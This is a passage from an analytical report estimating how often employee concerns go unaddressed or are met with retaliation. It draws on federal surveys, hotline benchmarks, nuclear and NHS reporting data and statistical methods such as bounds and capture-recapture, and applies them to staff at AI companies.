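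These answers give a rough estimate of how often concerns fail in organisations that are not in the news. About 29% of all reporters said that, as far as they knew, nobody had investigated or dealt with their concern. If bad treatment counts as punishment, the failure rate rises to between 42% and 71%, depending on how many people were both ignored and treated badly. Failure is therefore common even among concerns that never become public, at least in the view of those who raised them. With the publicity ratio of 60 from the earlier invented example, failures would make up 96% of public cases at a failure rate of 29%, and 99% at a rate of 71%.

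Staff surveys can also reveal when a company's account of its own procedures is wrong. All 36 organisations that supplied information on this said they assessed the risks to employees who report wrongdoing, but only 8% of reporters and 29% of managers knew of such an assessment in the case they described. Brown found no sign that reporters were better supported where written policies were stronger. Reporters fared better where people knew how the process worked and trusted management to act.

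### Witnesses who stayed silent

The share of observers who say nothing varies a great deal, partly because researchers count differently. In its 1992 and 2010 surveys, the board included friends, family and co-workers in its list of people an employee might have told. Some of the 65% who reported telling someone in the 2010 survey may therefore have told only people with no power to act. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) describes a 2019 study by Dungan and colleagues that used a very similar list but left out friends, family and co-workers. It found that 47% of 3,770 observers had reported. A 2004 study of a large US military base by Near and colleagues found that only 26% of 1,224 observers had.

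In both 1980 and 1983, 53% of witnesses who stayed silent told the Merit Systems Protection Board that they had not reported because they thought nothing would be done. About 20% cited fear of reprisal in 1980, and 37% did in 1983. Fear was at least as common among Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers, so people who keep quiet may not simply be more frightened than those who speak. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Beri and Baker recorded whether fear was present, while the board asked whether it was a reason for staying silent.

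The 2010 survey supports this. The board asked all respondents, including those who had seen nothing wrong, what would matter to them in deciding whether to report. Danger to people's lives mattered to 97%, and respondents cared more about whether the agency would act than about any unpleasant consequences for themselves. People may overstate their courage when the question is hypothetical. But if AI staff are similar, even a company that fully protects employees who report concerns will hear little from them if it ignores what they say.

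### Why known whistleblowers seem to fare worse

Retaliation appears to be more common among known whistleblowers than among ordinary reporters, though each study measures something slightly different.

| Sample | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1980 | Reprisal or threats against identified reporters | 20% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Reprisal or threats against identified reporters | 36% |
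| Brown | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 42% |
| Beri and Baker | Clear retaliation against famous whistleblowers | 57% |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | Pressure on insiders who later sued drug companies | 82% |

Selection may not explain the whole difference, because definitions alone can shift these percentages by as much. In the 2010 federal survey, 22% of identified reporters ticked "actual reprisal" in a list of possible effects, while 36% said yes to a general question about reprisal or threats. The Australian figure of 42% rises to 82% if it includes every reporter who experienced any negative effect, even stress. The figure for the drug company insiders is also 82%, but they were describing something quite different. Sampling error matters too, since the true figure for Beri and Baker's lists could be as low as 39%.

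Job loss leaves less room for differing definitions. In the 2010 federal survey, about 9% of those who reported reprisal or threats said they had been fired, or about 3% of identified reporters. Among Rothschild and Miethe's whistleblowers, two-thirds had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. But the federal figure is too low, because an employee whom the agency had fired would normally not have received the questionnaire. The board found it odd that anyone had ticked this answer, and suggested that those who did had since got their job back or found another federal post.

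Still, the employees the survey missed because they had left can't explain a gap that large. Identified reporters of wrongdoing made up about 3% of the federal workforce in 2010. If agencies had forced out two-thirds of all identified reporters, about two would be missing for each one still at work. Agencies would then have pushed out about 6% of their staff in one year for reporting wrongdoing, which is not believable. Some of the gap may be because known whistleblowers had years in which to lose their jobs, while the federal survey covered only the past 12 months. But most of it must come from the kinds of people and concerns that end up in samples of known whistleblowers.

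Missing people who had left their jobs might matter more for the broader measures of retaliation. The survey would need to have missed 49 victims who had left for every 100 identified reporters still at work, or about 1.5% of the workforce in a year, to raise the 2010 rate from 36% to Beri and Baker's 57%. That seems too high, but not absurd.

The severity of the wrongdoing is harder to separate from selection. In 2010, 39% of federal employees who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious problem was waste from a badly managed programme, and only 5% named a danger to public health or safety. Famous whistleblowers usually exposed something much graver. Brown found that managers treated people who reported wrongdoing worse when the wrongdoers were more senior. People who reported more serious wrongdoing also said managers had treated them somewhat worse. Grave concerns are therefore more likely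 both to provoke retaliation and to make the news.

For example, suppose that 1,000 employees raise concerns, of which 100 are grave. Half of the employees with grave concerns suffer retaliation, compared with a fifth of the others, so the overall rate is 23%. If the public hears only of grave concerns, and is three times as likely to hear of one when the employee suffered retaliation, 75% of public cases will involve retaliation. An employee with a grave concern would be wrong to rely on either number, because her actual risk is 50%. Many AI safety concerns are about the main product and the decisions of top executives, so the average for federal employees probably understates the risk of raising them.

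Whether the samples come from public or private organisations looks less important, because Brown found that whistleblowing worked in much the same way in both, although none of the studies is about AI companies. The decade may matter more. The share of identified federal reporters who said nothing had happened to them fell from 55% in 1980 to 37% in 1992, then rose to 44% in 2010. To measure the effect of selection properly, researchers would have to ask known whistleblowers and ordinary reporters the same questions about equally serious concerns in the same years.

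### What workforce surveys miss

The most serious gap is people who have left their employer, because dismissal is the clearest form of retaliation. The Australian survey partly solved this by letting people describe what had happened at a previous employer, and about a quarter of the reporters did so. This includes some people who were fired or resigned and then joined one of the 46 organisations, but not those who are unemployed or have left the field.

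Surveys also miss retaliation that happens after employees answer. If a survey covers 12 months and reports are spread evenly over them, only six months on average have passed since an employee's report. A poor appraisal or missed promotion may come later than that. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for relying on cross-sectional studies, which question people only once. Fischer and Gollwitzer knew of no study that had measured employees before anyone could tell which of them would become whistleblowers.

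The review by Edirisinghe and colleagues covers 34 studies of what happens after someone blows the whistle. Of these, 31 looked only at the whistleblower's side, two only at the wrongdoer's, and one only at other people's. Twenty used only American participants. The review is itself selective, since it excluded 656 of the 1,077 papers it found because their journals were not in a ranking by Australian business schools. Even so, evidence from both sides of the same dispute seems to be very rare.

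Researchers who have only one side's account can't easily tell retaliation from an unwelcome decision that would have happened anyway. The Merit Systems Protection Board suggests that some employees infer retaliation when a supervisor explains a decision badly. It also warns that many acts employees experience as reprisal, such as shunning, are legal. Retaliation can also go unrecognized, because a manager who wants to punish someone discreetly can invent a plausible reason.

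People may also exaggerate how often they spoke up. Fischer and Gollwitzer point out that participants can easily guess what such a survey is about and can give a flattering answer without consequence, though those who never reported anything would have to lie to claim they had. They consider surveys of past behaviour more trustworthy in this respect than studies that ask people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. In two of those studies, 65% and 88% of participants said they would report.

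Non-response could bias the results in either direction. In 2010, 42% of the federal employees who received the survey did not answer. People with a grievance might be more eager than others to reply, but people who have suffered for speaking up may have learned not to trust an official questionnaire.

Most surveys also mix different kinds of complaints. In the Australian data, 34% of reporters had raised only a workplace or personal grievance, such as bullying or unfair promotion. About 20% had raised only a matter of public interest, such as fraud or a danger to the public, and 47% had raised both. Leaving out the grievances wouldn't necessarily lower the rate of retaliation, because reporters with mixed concerns fared worst. Managers and compliance staff said that reporters were mistreated in 54% of mixed cases. Organisations often mistook these cases for personal quarrels and handled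 them through the wrong process. An AI researcher has a mixed concern if she says that her team lacks the resources to test a model and that her manager is sidelining her for complaining about it.

### What AI staff have said

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has interviewed and surveyed people who work at AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to these companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. It says that a large share of them did not know of, or did not understand, their company's internal whistleblowing system, and that AI employees suspect a report would achieve nothing or might even be a trap. One former insider claimed that managers automatically learned which employees had attended training on internal whistleblowing.

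The appeal includes no sample size for the interviews or for AIWI's anonymous survey, and no description of how AIWI found the participants. "A large share" could therefore be six people out of ten or 60 out of 100. People who agree to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. AIWI was also using the results to argue for a change it wanted.

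The findings are still plausible. In 1992, 67% of US federal employees said they knew little or nothing about what they could do if they faced retaliation for whistleblowing. By 2010, after Congress had made training compulsory, 55% said their agency had told them about their rights and 24% said it had not. Of those whose agency had told them, 74% thought the protections adequate, compared with 14% of the others. If AI staff are badly informed, they may be no worse informed than federal employees were before the training.

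One participant in AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This fits the Australian results, in which stress, isolation and disrupted work were much more common than dismissal. The publicly known AI cases, by contrast, are mostly dismissals. The quotation suggests that lawmakers who think only about firing may overlook the kind of retaliation that some employees expect, though a single quotation can't show how many AI employees have this fear or whether it is justified.

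The company Gladstone AI had earlier collected private concerns for a report to the US State Department. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, writes that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, but does not say how many of the 200 worked at these companies. Some employees told Gladstone privately that their employer was lax about safety or could not contain a very capable system. According to the report, many technical staff thought that their company's security could not withstand a sustained attempt to steal its technology.

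These people had serious concerns and had not gone public, so a collection of known whistleblowers would have missed them. Jeremie Harris, a co-author, told Perrigo that many feared losing their influence over future decisions if they spoke out. Unlike fear of punishment, that motive could keep well-placed employees silent even at a company that never retaliates. But the employees were not chosen as a sample of a workforce, and Perrigo's article doesn't establish whether they had first told a manager. The article therefore shows that hidden concerns existed in 2024, but not how common they were or what the companies did about them.

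### A survey that would fill the gap

A useful survey of AI employees would begin with a list of everyone who worked at a company in the past two years, including contractors. The company would give the list, with personal email addresses for those who have left, to an independent research group and would never see individual answers. It would also have to promise in writing that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do not apply to the survey. People who accepted a settlement might still be afraid to describe it, so the questionnaire should let them say only that they left under an agreement not to talk.

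The researchers would need to ask about worries as well as wrongdoing. They should then ask about the most serious one:

- whether the employee told anybody, and if so whether it was a conversation or a formal report;
- whether anyone examined the concern, and whether the employee received an answer with reasons;
- whether specific things happened afterwards, such as a move to another team, exclusion from meetings, a poor appraisal or dismissal;
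- whether the concern ever became public.

Splitting the answers to the last question by how the concern ended would give a direct estimate of the publicity ratio. Managers should also describe cases they handled, as in the Australian study, and researchers could check some answers against company records.

Everyone should receive the questionnaire, not just a sample. At a company with 2,000 current and former staff, a 60% response rate would give 1,200 replies. If between 11% (as in the 2010 federal survey) and 41% (as in the Australian one) of them had seen something worrying, and about two-thirds of those had reported it, there would be roughly 90 to 340 reporters. With 90 reporters, a retaliation rate of 36% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a very bad company from a good one, but not to rank companies that are close together.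 The researchers would also have to combine small safety teams before publishing anything, because a detailed breakdown could reveal who said what.

Surveys should also question the same people again a year later, even if they have changed jobs. This would catch delayed retaliation and show whether employees who had raised concerns were more likely to leave than similar colleagues who had not.

If a company refuses to take part, outsiders could build their own list of people to survey from professional networking sites and the names on research papers. They would reach many former employees, but they would find well-known researchers more easily than security staff or contractors, and they would not know exactly what share of the workforce had answered.

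Estimating the publicity ratio would take longer than measuring retaliation. If AI staff talk to journalists as rarely as federal employees did, the 1,200 replies would include about one to three people who had gone to the press. Researchers would have to combine replies from several companies and years before they could say much about how often each kind of concern becomes public.

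## Records of internal reports in other industries

A company's hotline log records a concern when an employee reports it, before anyone knows the outcome, so it includes complaints that a manager settles within a week as well as those that end in court. Several industries have kept such records for years, and researchers, vendors and regulators publish totals from them. These totals show that the public hears of very few formal reports, but they contain much less information about what happened to the rest.

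### Two million reports to listed companies

US law has required listed companies to run internal whistleblowing systems since 2002, but for years outsiders had little idea whether employees used them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) was the first academic study of the question. NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems, gave Stubben and Welch data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US firms. The data included the type of each report, how often managers opened it and how the review ended, but not the employee's own words or any names.

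Stubben and Welch measured how actively a company used its internal reporting system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them, and how often managers looked at them. Managers opened the average report six times, according to Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*. So most of these companies probably weren't running a hotline just to satisfy the law, although managers can open a report without fixing the problem.

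The study then compared the number of reports with later lawsuits and government fines. Companies with more reports should face more lawsuits and fines if they get those reports because they have more problems, but fewer if the reports help managers deal with problems early. The study found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and fines, and paid less when they did have them.

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that companies whose internal reporting systems were used one standard deviation more (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. These differences are small. A company with 25 pending lawsuits would have about 24. The association was stronger over three years.

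The analysis controlled for company size and industry. Without those controls, one industry whose employees complain often but rarely sue could have produced the result.

This doesn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits. Executives who take complaints seriously probably also train their managers well and hire good lawyers, which could keep the company out of court even if nobody used the hotline. Welch told Financial Advisor, an investment magazine, that larger and more profitable firms have more resources for good governance, including hotlines. Ethical Systems describes the heaviest users as smaller, older and more profitable. The two accounts seem to conflict on size, but both suggest that heavy users differ from other companies in ways besides their hotline use.

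The lawsuits counted were those pending in the year after the reports, but this timing is only weak evidence that the reports reduced lawsuits. Lawsuits can last for years, and a company with few of them this year will usually have few next year too. Better evidence would come from a change unrelated to how well a company is run. For example, if a new law made some companies advertise their hotlines, and reports then rose and lawsuits fell only at those companies, the extra reports would be a likely cause.

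Lawsuits and fines also mainly measure harm to the company. An employer can avoid lawsuits by fixing what employees report or by paying them to keep quiet, and either would look like success in these data. A fall in lawsuits doesn't show that the people who spoke up kept their jobs.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that more internal reports do not necessarily mean more problems, and their evidence supports this. They add that a high number of reports indicates that management is trying to address problems early, but a correlation can't establish that.

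Welch also told Corporate Board Member that reports become public when managers treat them as a liability, and that nobody hears about the managers who use them to solve problems. This describes visibility bias well, but the study compared company-wide totals and did not measure how often a single report becomes public, so it can't be used to calculate the publicity ratio.

### What a vendor's benchmark measures

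NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) gives more recent figures, covering 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems and detailed benchmarks, so it benefits if its customers believe that a high volume of reports is a good sign.

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Anonymous reports | 55% |
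| Substantiation rate | 44% |
| Days to close a case | 28 |
| Share of all reports that concerned retaliation | 1.2% |
| Substantiation rate for retaliation reports | 16% |

The first four figures are medians, so half of the organisations were above each figure and half below. The last two are calculated from the reports of all organisations combined.

The reporting rate is the highest NAVEX has recorded, up from 1.57 in each of the previous two years. NAVEX sees this partly as a sign of stronger reporting cultures, which may be true, but there is no normal rate to compare the new one with. Even excluding the organisations with the highest and lowest tenth of rates, the range was 0.3 to 13.6 per 100 employees.

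Part of this variation comes from how organisations count reports. Those that logged reports from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees. Those that logged only web and hotline reports had a median of 1.06. *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from Safecall, another vendor, gives one report per 365 employees, or about 0.27 per 100. This lower rate doesn't show that Safecall's clients have a sixth as much misconduct as NAVEX's, or that their employees are six times as frightened.

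NAVEX also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. An organisation with 500 employees therefore needs at least two reports per 100 employees to be included. This raises the typical reporting rate for small organisations in the data, so a small AI company that compared itself with them could wrongly appear to receive unusually few reports.

Case closure times are also easy to misread. Between 15% and 25% of cases, depending on the category, closed on the day they arrived, but NAVEX warns that such cases have often only moved to another department, which is still investigating them.

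The retaliation figure can be low even when retaliation is common, because an employee who has just suffered for using a hotline has little reason to use it again. In the surveys, 36% of identified federal reporters described reprisals or threats. Suppose that 100 employees file reports, 36 suffer reprisals, and one of the 36 files a second report about it. Only one of the 101 reports in the log, or about 1%, would then concern retaliation. NAVEX cautions that few reports of retaliation do not necessarily mean a low risk of it.

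### Two reports or forty

Suppose two firms each have 1,000 employees. Firm A receives two reports in a year and Firm B receives 40. Firm A may have fewer problems, or its employees may not trust the hotline. To find out which, we need to know how many employees saw a problem. An anonymous survey of the whole workforce can estimate this. The table assumes that nobody files more than one report.

| | Reports | Employees who saw a problem | Share of them who reported it |
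|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, if it has few problems | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Firm A, if employees do not trust the hotline | 2 | 80 | 2.5% |
| Firm B | 40 | 60 | 67% |

If only three employees of Firm A saw a problem, Firm A is better run than Firm B, and its employees are just as willing to speak up. If 80 employees saw a problem, Firm A has more problems than Firm B, and its managers don't know about most of them.

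Some companies want few internal reports. In the NAVEX article *Research*, Stubben and Welch write that compliance officers told them many executive teams aim for zero reports. They point out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the reporting system. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

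Employees in some organisations may also think that the hotline is only for fraud. NAVEX found that in the organisations with the fewest reports per employee, accounting and auditing made up an unusually large share of reports, and workplace conduct an unusually small one.

Firm A could have a high substantiation rate because its employees are afraid, even though NAVEX generally regards a high rate as a sign of well-informed employees and effective investigations. If only those with conclusive evidence dare to report, both reports could prove correct, and the rate would be 100% although 78 people had kept quiet.

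Stubben and Welch's data contain a hint of this. Welch told Corporate Board Member that companies were 48% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than reports from direct witnesses. He suggested two explanations but could not tell which was right. Witnesses might be too afraid to come forward about the most serious matters, or people might bother to pass on second-hand information only when it is serious.

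### Nuclear plants and their regulator

It is also useful to compare a firm's internal reports with the number of employees who take concerns outside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to which workers can take allegations, monitors this number at each reactor site. Many plants have an employee concerns programme, which lets workers raise a concern without going through their managers. The NRC advises plants to maintain an environment in which people feel free to raise safety concerns, though no regulation requires it. A sudden increase in allegations to the NRC may mean that workers no longer trust the plant's own channels.

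The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. When looking for problems at particular reactors, it counts only allegations from current and former employees and contractors and from anonymous sources. The median site had three such allegations in 2024. The NRC examines a site more closely if its count is well above the median, and sets a higher threshold for larger sites because sites with more workers usually produce more allegations. Major projects can also affect the count. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia produced 38 such allegations in 2021, during their construction, and four in 2024.

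Two sites exceeded the threshold in 2024. At one of them, Saint Lucie in Florida, allegations rose from 4 to 20. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that these staff felt free to raise concerns, although most were reluctant to use the employee concerns programme. The inspectors also spoke to about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command.

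At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11. Inspectors questioned 179 people and judged that workers were comfortable raising concerns. So only one of the two increases reflected a serious problem with speaking up, and the NRC had to interview employees to find out which one.

At Quad Cities, the employee concerns programme received more nuclear safety concerns than in the previous year, so the outside allegations had not replaced internal reports. At Saint Lucie, the NRC and the plant's programme both received more concerns from operations. But the NRC also received six complaints of retaliation for raising a safety concern, which it calls discrimination, while the plant's programme received none. Anyone who relied only on the programme's records would have concluded that nobody was complaining of retaliation. The NRC did not substantiate any of the six complaints, and a third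 of the employees chose not to pursue theirs, so the plant may not have retaliated against anyone.

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which includes allegations from everyone outside the agency, shows that allegations at Saint Lucie fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. Inspectors interviewed 29 people in March 2025, most of them in operations, and found no new problems, which makes a real improvement more likely. Without those interviews, the fall could also mean that employees had given up raising concerns.

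The NRC's annual report gives the number of allegations at each reactor site but describes the plants' own programmes only in words, so outsiders don't know what share of concerns goes to the regulator. The 20 concerns about Saint Lucie that went to the regulator in 2024 would have been 10% of the total if the plant's own programme had received 180, and half if it had received 20.

The NRC's substantiation rates can also be misleading. Over five years, it confirmed about 22% of concerns about reactors, half the median rate for NAVEX's clients. This may be because plants fix many of the obvious problems themselves and the NRC mostly receives disputed ones, not because nuclear workers are less reliable. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had confirmed none of the discrimination concerns from 2024, but that rate is almost meaningless because so few had reached a verdict. Most of those that warranted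 an investigation were still open. Of the ones it had closed after an initial check found them plausible, 83% ended because the employee withdrew.

### The English health service

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) can bring concerns to Freedom to Speak Up guardians in their organisations. The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) gives national totals for each year. In this data, "detriment" means that the person who spoke up believes they suffered for it.

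| | 2017/18 | 2021/22 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 20,362 | 37,770 |
| Anonymous | 17.7% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Involved patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Involved perceived detriment | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

Cases rose more than fivefold in eight years. More staff presumably learned about the guardians and trusted them, and more organisations began to send in figures, so the rise doesn't show that the health service became five times as dangerous. The share of cases about patient safety or quality fell by almost half, but only because other kinds of case grew faster. The number of patient safety or quality cases nearly tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618.

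New categories can also create apparent trends. In 2022/23, the office added figures for inappropriate attitudes and behaviours, which accounted for 30% of cases. The share involving bullying or harassment fell from 32% to 22% that year, probably in part because guardians recorded some of that behaviour under the new category.

The low figure for detriment, like NAVEX's figure for retaliation, is weak evidence of the risk to an employee. Someone who goes to a guardian before telling a manager has not yet given the manager anything to punish. If the manager retaliates later, the guardian may not hear about it.

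Guardians also ask people whether they would speak up again. In 2025/26, 76% of the 10,387 who answered said yes, down from 85% in 2019/20. The share who said no was still about 3%, while the share who didn't know had more than doubled to 14%, so the fall seems to reflect uncertainty more than regret. There were about 28 responses for every 100 cases that year, and people who felt let down may have been less likely to answer. *Speaking Up annual data report published* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) also describes declining confidence that organisations will address concerns.

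The case data do not show whether anybody fixed the problem. GSL's *Turning data into intelligence*, a critique of the national figures, argues that some themes are over-reported. It also points out that there is no national information about the outcomes of cases that a guardian does not escalate, such as those that end with a conversation between the employee and their line manager. GSL says these cases are a large part of guardians' work. Many of them may be the quietly addressed concerns that are missing from public view.

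The future of the figures is also uncertain. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) was its last, because the office was preparing to close after a government review. Its responsibilities are moving to care providers, overseen by their regulator, the Care Quality Commission. If each provider decides what counts as a case, it will be even harder to compare hospitals or years.

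### What the records leave out

In aviation, people sometimes use the voluntary, confidential reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to estimate how common a problem is. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that the reports are not a statistically valid dataset and that claims based on how often something is reported need caution. If reports of a certain mistake double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or they may only have become more willing to report it.

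The rules of the system also affect who reports. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents, according to its *Business Rules*. A pilot who has broken a rule may therefore be more willing to file a report. NASA enters fewer than 20% of the reports into its database and passes those about accidents to another agency, so the number of entries for each problem also depends on which reports NASA includes.

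A company's hotline log has a similar weakness because employees often raise concerns informally first. Concerns that managers resolve at that stage are missing from the log for much the same reason that they are missing from the newspapers. Suppose that 100 employees take a concern to their manager, and the managers resolve 70. Of the other 30 employees, ten file a formal report and 20 give up. The compliance team resolves five of the ten reports. Half of the concerns in the log are therefore unresolved, although the company failed to resolve only 25 of the original 100.

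The company also decides how to classify the outcome, usually without any outside check. NAVEX excludes reports closed for insufficient information when it calculates the substantiation rate. If a company confirms 30 allegations, rejects 40 and closes 30 for insufficient information, its rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%. If it reclassifies 20 of the rejected allegations as having insufficient information, the rate rises to 60%, even though the investigations are no better. Reports of retaliation are especially awkward because the company has to judge its own managers. Their low substantiation rate could mean that most are mistaken, that retaliation is hard to prove, or that investigators are too lenient with managers.

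Companies may also confirm a problem and then do nothing about it. In 2025, NAVEX's clients took no action in about 14% of the cases they had substantiated. The figure was 22% for cases about the environment, health and safety, and 36% across all categories at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees. Some of these problems may have needed no further action by the time they were confirmed, but the people who reported them may have seen only that nothing happened.

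In Stubben and Welch's data, 55% of formal reports concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, and 8% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although US law had required internal reporting systems in order to catch accounting problems. That share fell after 2010, when a new law began to reward people who reported such problems to the authorities. Some of the most serious financial concerns may therefore have bypassed the internal systems.

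NAVEX has no category for dangerous AI systems. The closest of its 24 categories is product quality and safety, which made up 0.7% of reports in 2025. An AI company with 2,000 employees and NAVEX's median reporting rate would receive 33 reports a year. If 0.7% of them were about product quality and safety, it would receive one of those about every four years. AI researchers would probably report such problems more often. Still, the company's overall substantiation rate might mainly reflect how it handles complaints about colleagues. Substantiation rates vary widely by subject, and NAVEX's clients confirmed 69% of reports about product quality and safety but only 32% of those about discrimination.

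Many AI safety concerns are also predictions, which an investigator can't confirm the way she can confirm a theft. To show whether the company took such a concern seriously, the record would have to include who examined it and what answer the employee received.

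## Experiments and statistical estimates of unseen cases

A company's log misses some concerns and records no clear outcome for others. Several methods can estimate what the log leaves out, and some depend on stronger assumptions than others.

### Bounds

Suppose a company logs 60 reports in a year. Outsiders know that it addressed 30 and failed to address 15, but they don't know what happened to the other 15. The share it addressed is therefore between 50% (30 of 60), if it addressed none of the other 15, and 75% (45 of 60), if it addressed all of them.

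The economist Charles Manski developed this worst-case reasoning into a general method from about 1990, and Beri and Baker used the same logic for facts they could not find. The method assumes nothing about how the missing reports ended. The 45 known outcomes alone give a share of 67%, which is right only if the missing reports went equally well on average.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range. Companies probably keep better track of concerns they dealt with properly, so the missing reports may have gone worse than the known ones. If the company addressed the missing reports no more often than the known ones, it addressed at most 10 of the missing 15, and the upper limit falls from 75% to 67%. Manski argues more generally that a range narrowed by an assumption is also easier to doubt. A sceptic can reject this assumption and still accept the range of 50% to 75%.

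Bounds become useless when the total number of concerns is unknown, as it is for anyone who relies on press reports. If employees also raised 60 concerns that never reached the log, the share that was addressed could be anywhere from 25% to 88%. With 240 such concerns, the range is 10% to 95%, and with no limit on their number it approaches 0% to 100%.

An AI company would need to publish only three numbers a year to make bounds possible: the number of concerns it logged, the number it addressed, and the number it failed to address. These totals would reveal little about any single concern. But the bounds would be wrong if the company counted dismissed concerns as addressed, so someone independent would have to check how it classified them.

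### Capture–recapture

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish.

The same method can estimate how many concerns a company's employees have. Suppose the company's log contains 40 concerns, a confidential survey finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The log contains 10 of the 25 survey concerns, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all concerns, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 55, so 45 are on neither.

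Such an estimate could supply the total number of concerns needed to calculate bounds. If the company addressed 35 of the 55 known concerns and failed to address the other 20, it addressed between 35% and 80% of the estimated 100. That range is wide, but it accounts for unseen concerns.

The estimate assumes independence, meaning that a concern in the log is as likely as any other to turn up in the survey. This is doubtful at an AI company, because an employee who is too frightened to file a report may also be too frightened to answer a survey. Suppose there are 200 concerns, and the people behind 100 of them will never file a report or answer a survey. The other 100 concerns produce the 40, the 25 and the overlap of 10, so the formula still gives 100, half the true number. In general, the estimate is too low if concerns missing from one list tend to be missing from the other.

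The estimate could also be too high, because employees who have already filed a report may see no point in repeating it in a survey. If that reduced the overlap from 10 to 5 while the survey still found 25 concerns, the estimate would double from 100 to 200. Fear seems the more likely problem, so treating the 100 as a rough minimum is safer.

Chance also makes the estimate imprecise, even if the lists are independent. With an overlap of 10, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 160. For grave concerns alone, there might be four in the log, three in the survey and one in both, which gives an estimate of 12. One more match would halve the estimate to six, and with no match the formula would divide by zero.

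Someone also has to match survey answers to log entries that describe the same concern, which is hard to do confidentially. In a team of eight, a description detailed enough to match would probably also identify its author. An independent research group could hold both lists and give the company only the totals. Alternatively, the survey could ask whether the employee filed a formal report, although someone who told a manager may not know whether the manager logged it. With either method, overlooking two of the ten matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 125.

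A third list, such as concerns people mention when leaving the company, could help researchers find out whether two of the lists depend on each other, but it would not reveal employees who avoid all three.

### A sudden increase in scrutiny

People sometimes discover hidden cases because an outside event makes them look harder. In late 2001, an accounting scandal brought down the energy company Enron and then its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had also audited about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States. These companies had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists, and investors betting on falling share prices all had good reason to check the old accounts carefully.

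Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this episode to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before December 2001, too early for the new scrutiny to have deterred it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose misconduct came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of the other companies. If misconduct was equally common in both groups, and all of it came out at the former clients, then 3% of the other companies had also committed misconduct, and normal scrutiny had caught only a third of them.

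The real estimate was also one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Dyck and colleagues infer from this that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use the word "fraud" loosely, because the companies settled these cases before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that the clients were more prone to it. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference.

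The second assumption is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. This is almost certainly too strong, and if some of that fraud stayed hidden, normal scrutiny catches even less than a third. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on detection. They based it on accounting restatements and fraud that auditors had exposed, because new auditors were likely to find these. Two other measures, shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud and SEC enforcement actions, gave detection rates of 47% and 52%. Dyck and colleagues think these two rates are especially likely to be too high, because the extra scrutiny probably exposed less of what these measures count.

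The result shows that hidden misconduct can be at least twice as common as detected misconduct, even in a heavily audited area. But the one-third figure can't be used as the probability that a concern raised without success at an AI company becomes public. Accounting fraud leaves traces in documents that outsiders inspect every year, while a manager who ignores a warning may leave no trace.

A similar study of AI companies would need an event that exposed old concerns at some companies but not others, for reasons unrelated to how each company treats its staff. Andersen's other clients came under suspicion because of a scandal at Enron, whereas AI companies mostly attract scrutiny through their own conduct. When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement promises in 2024, it became easier for them to talk about past events, but this followed a scandal about OpenAI's own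 exit agreements.

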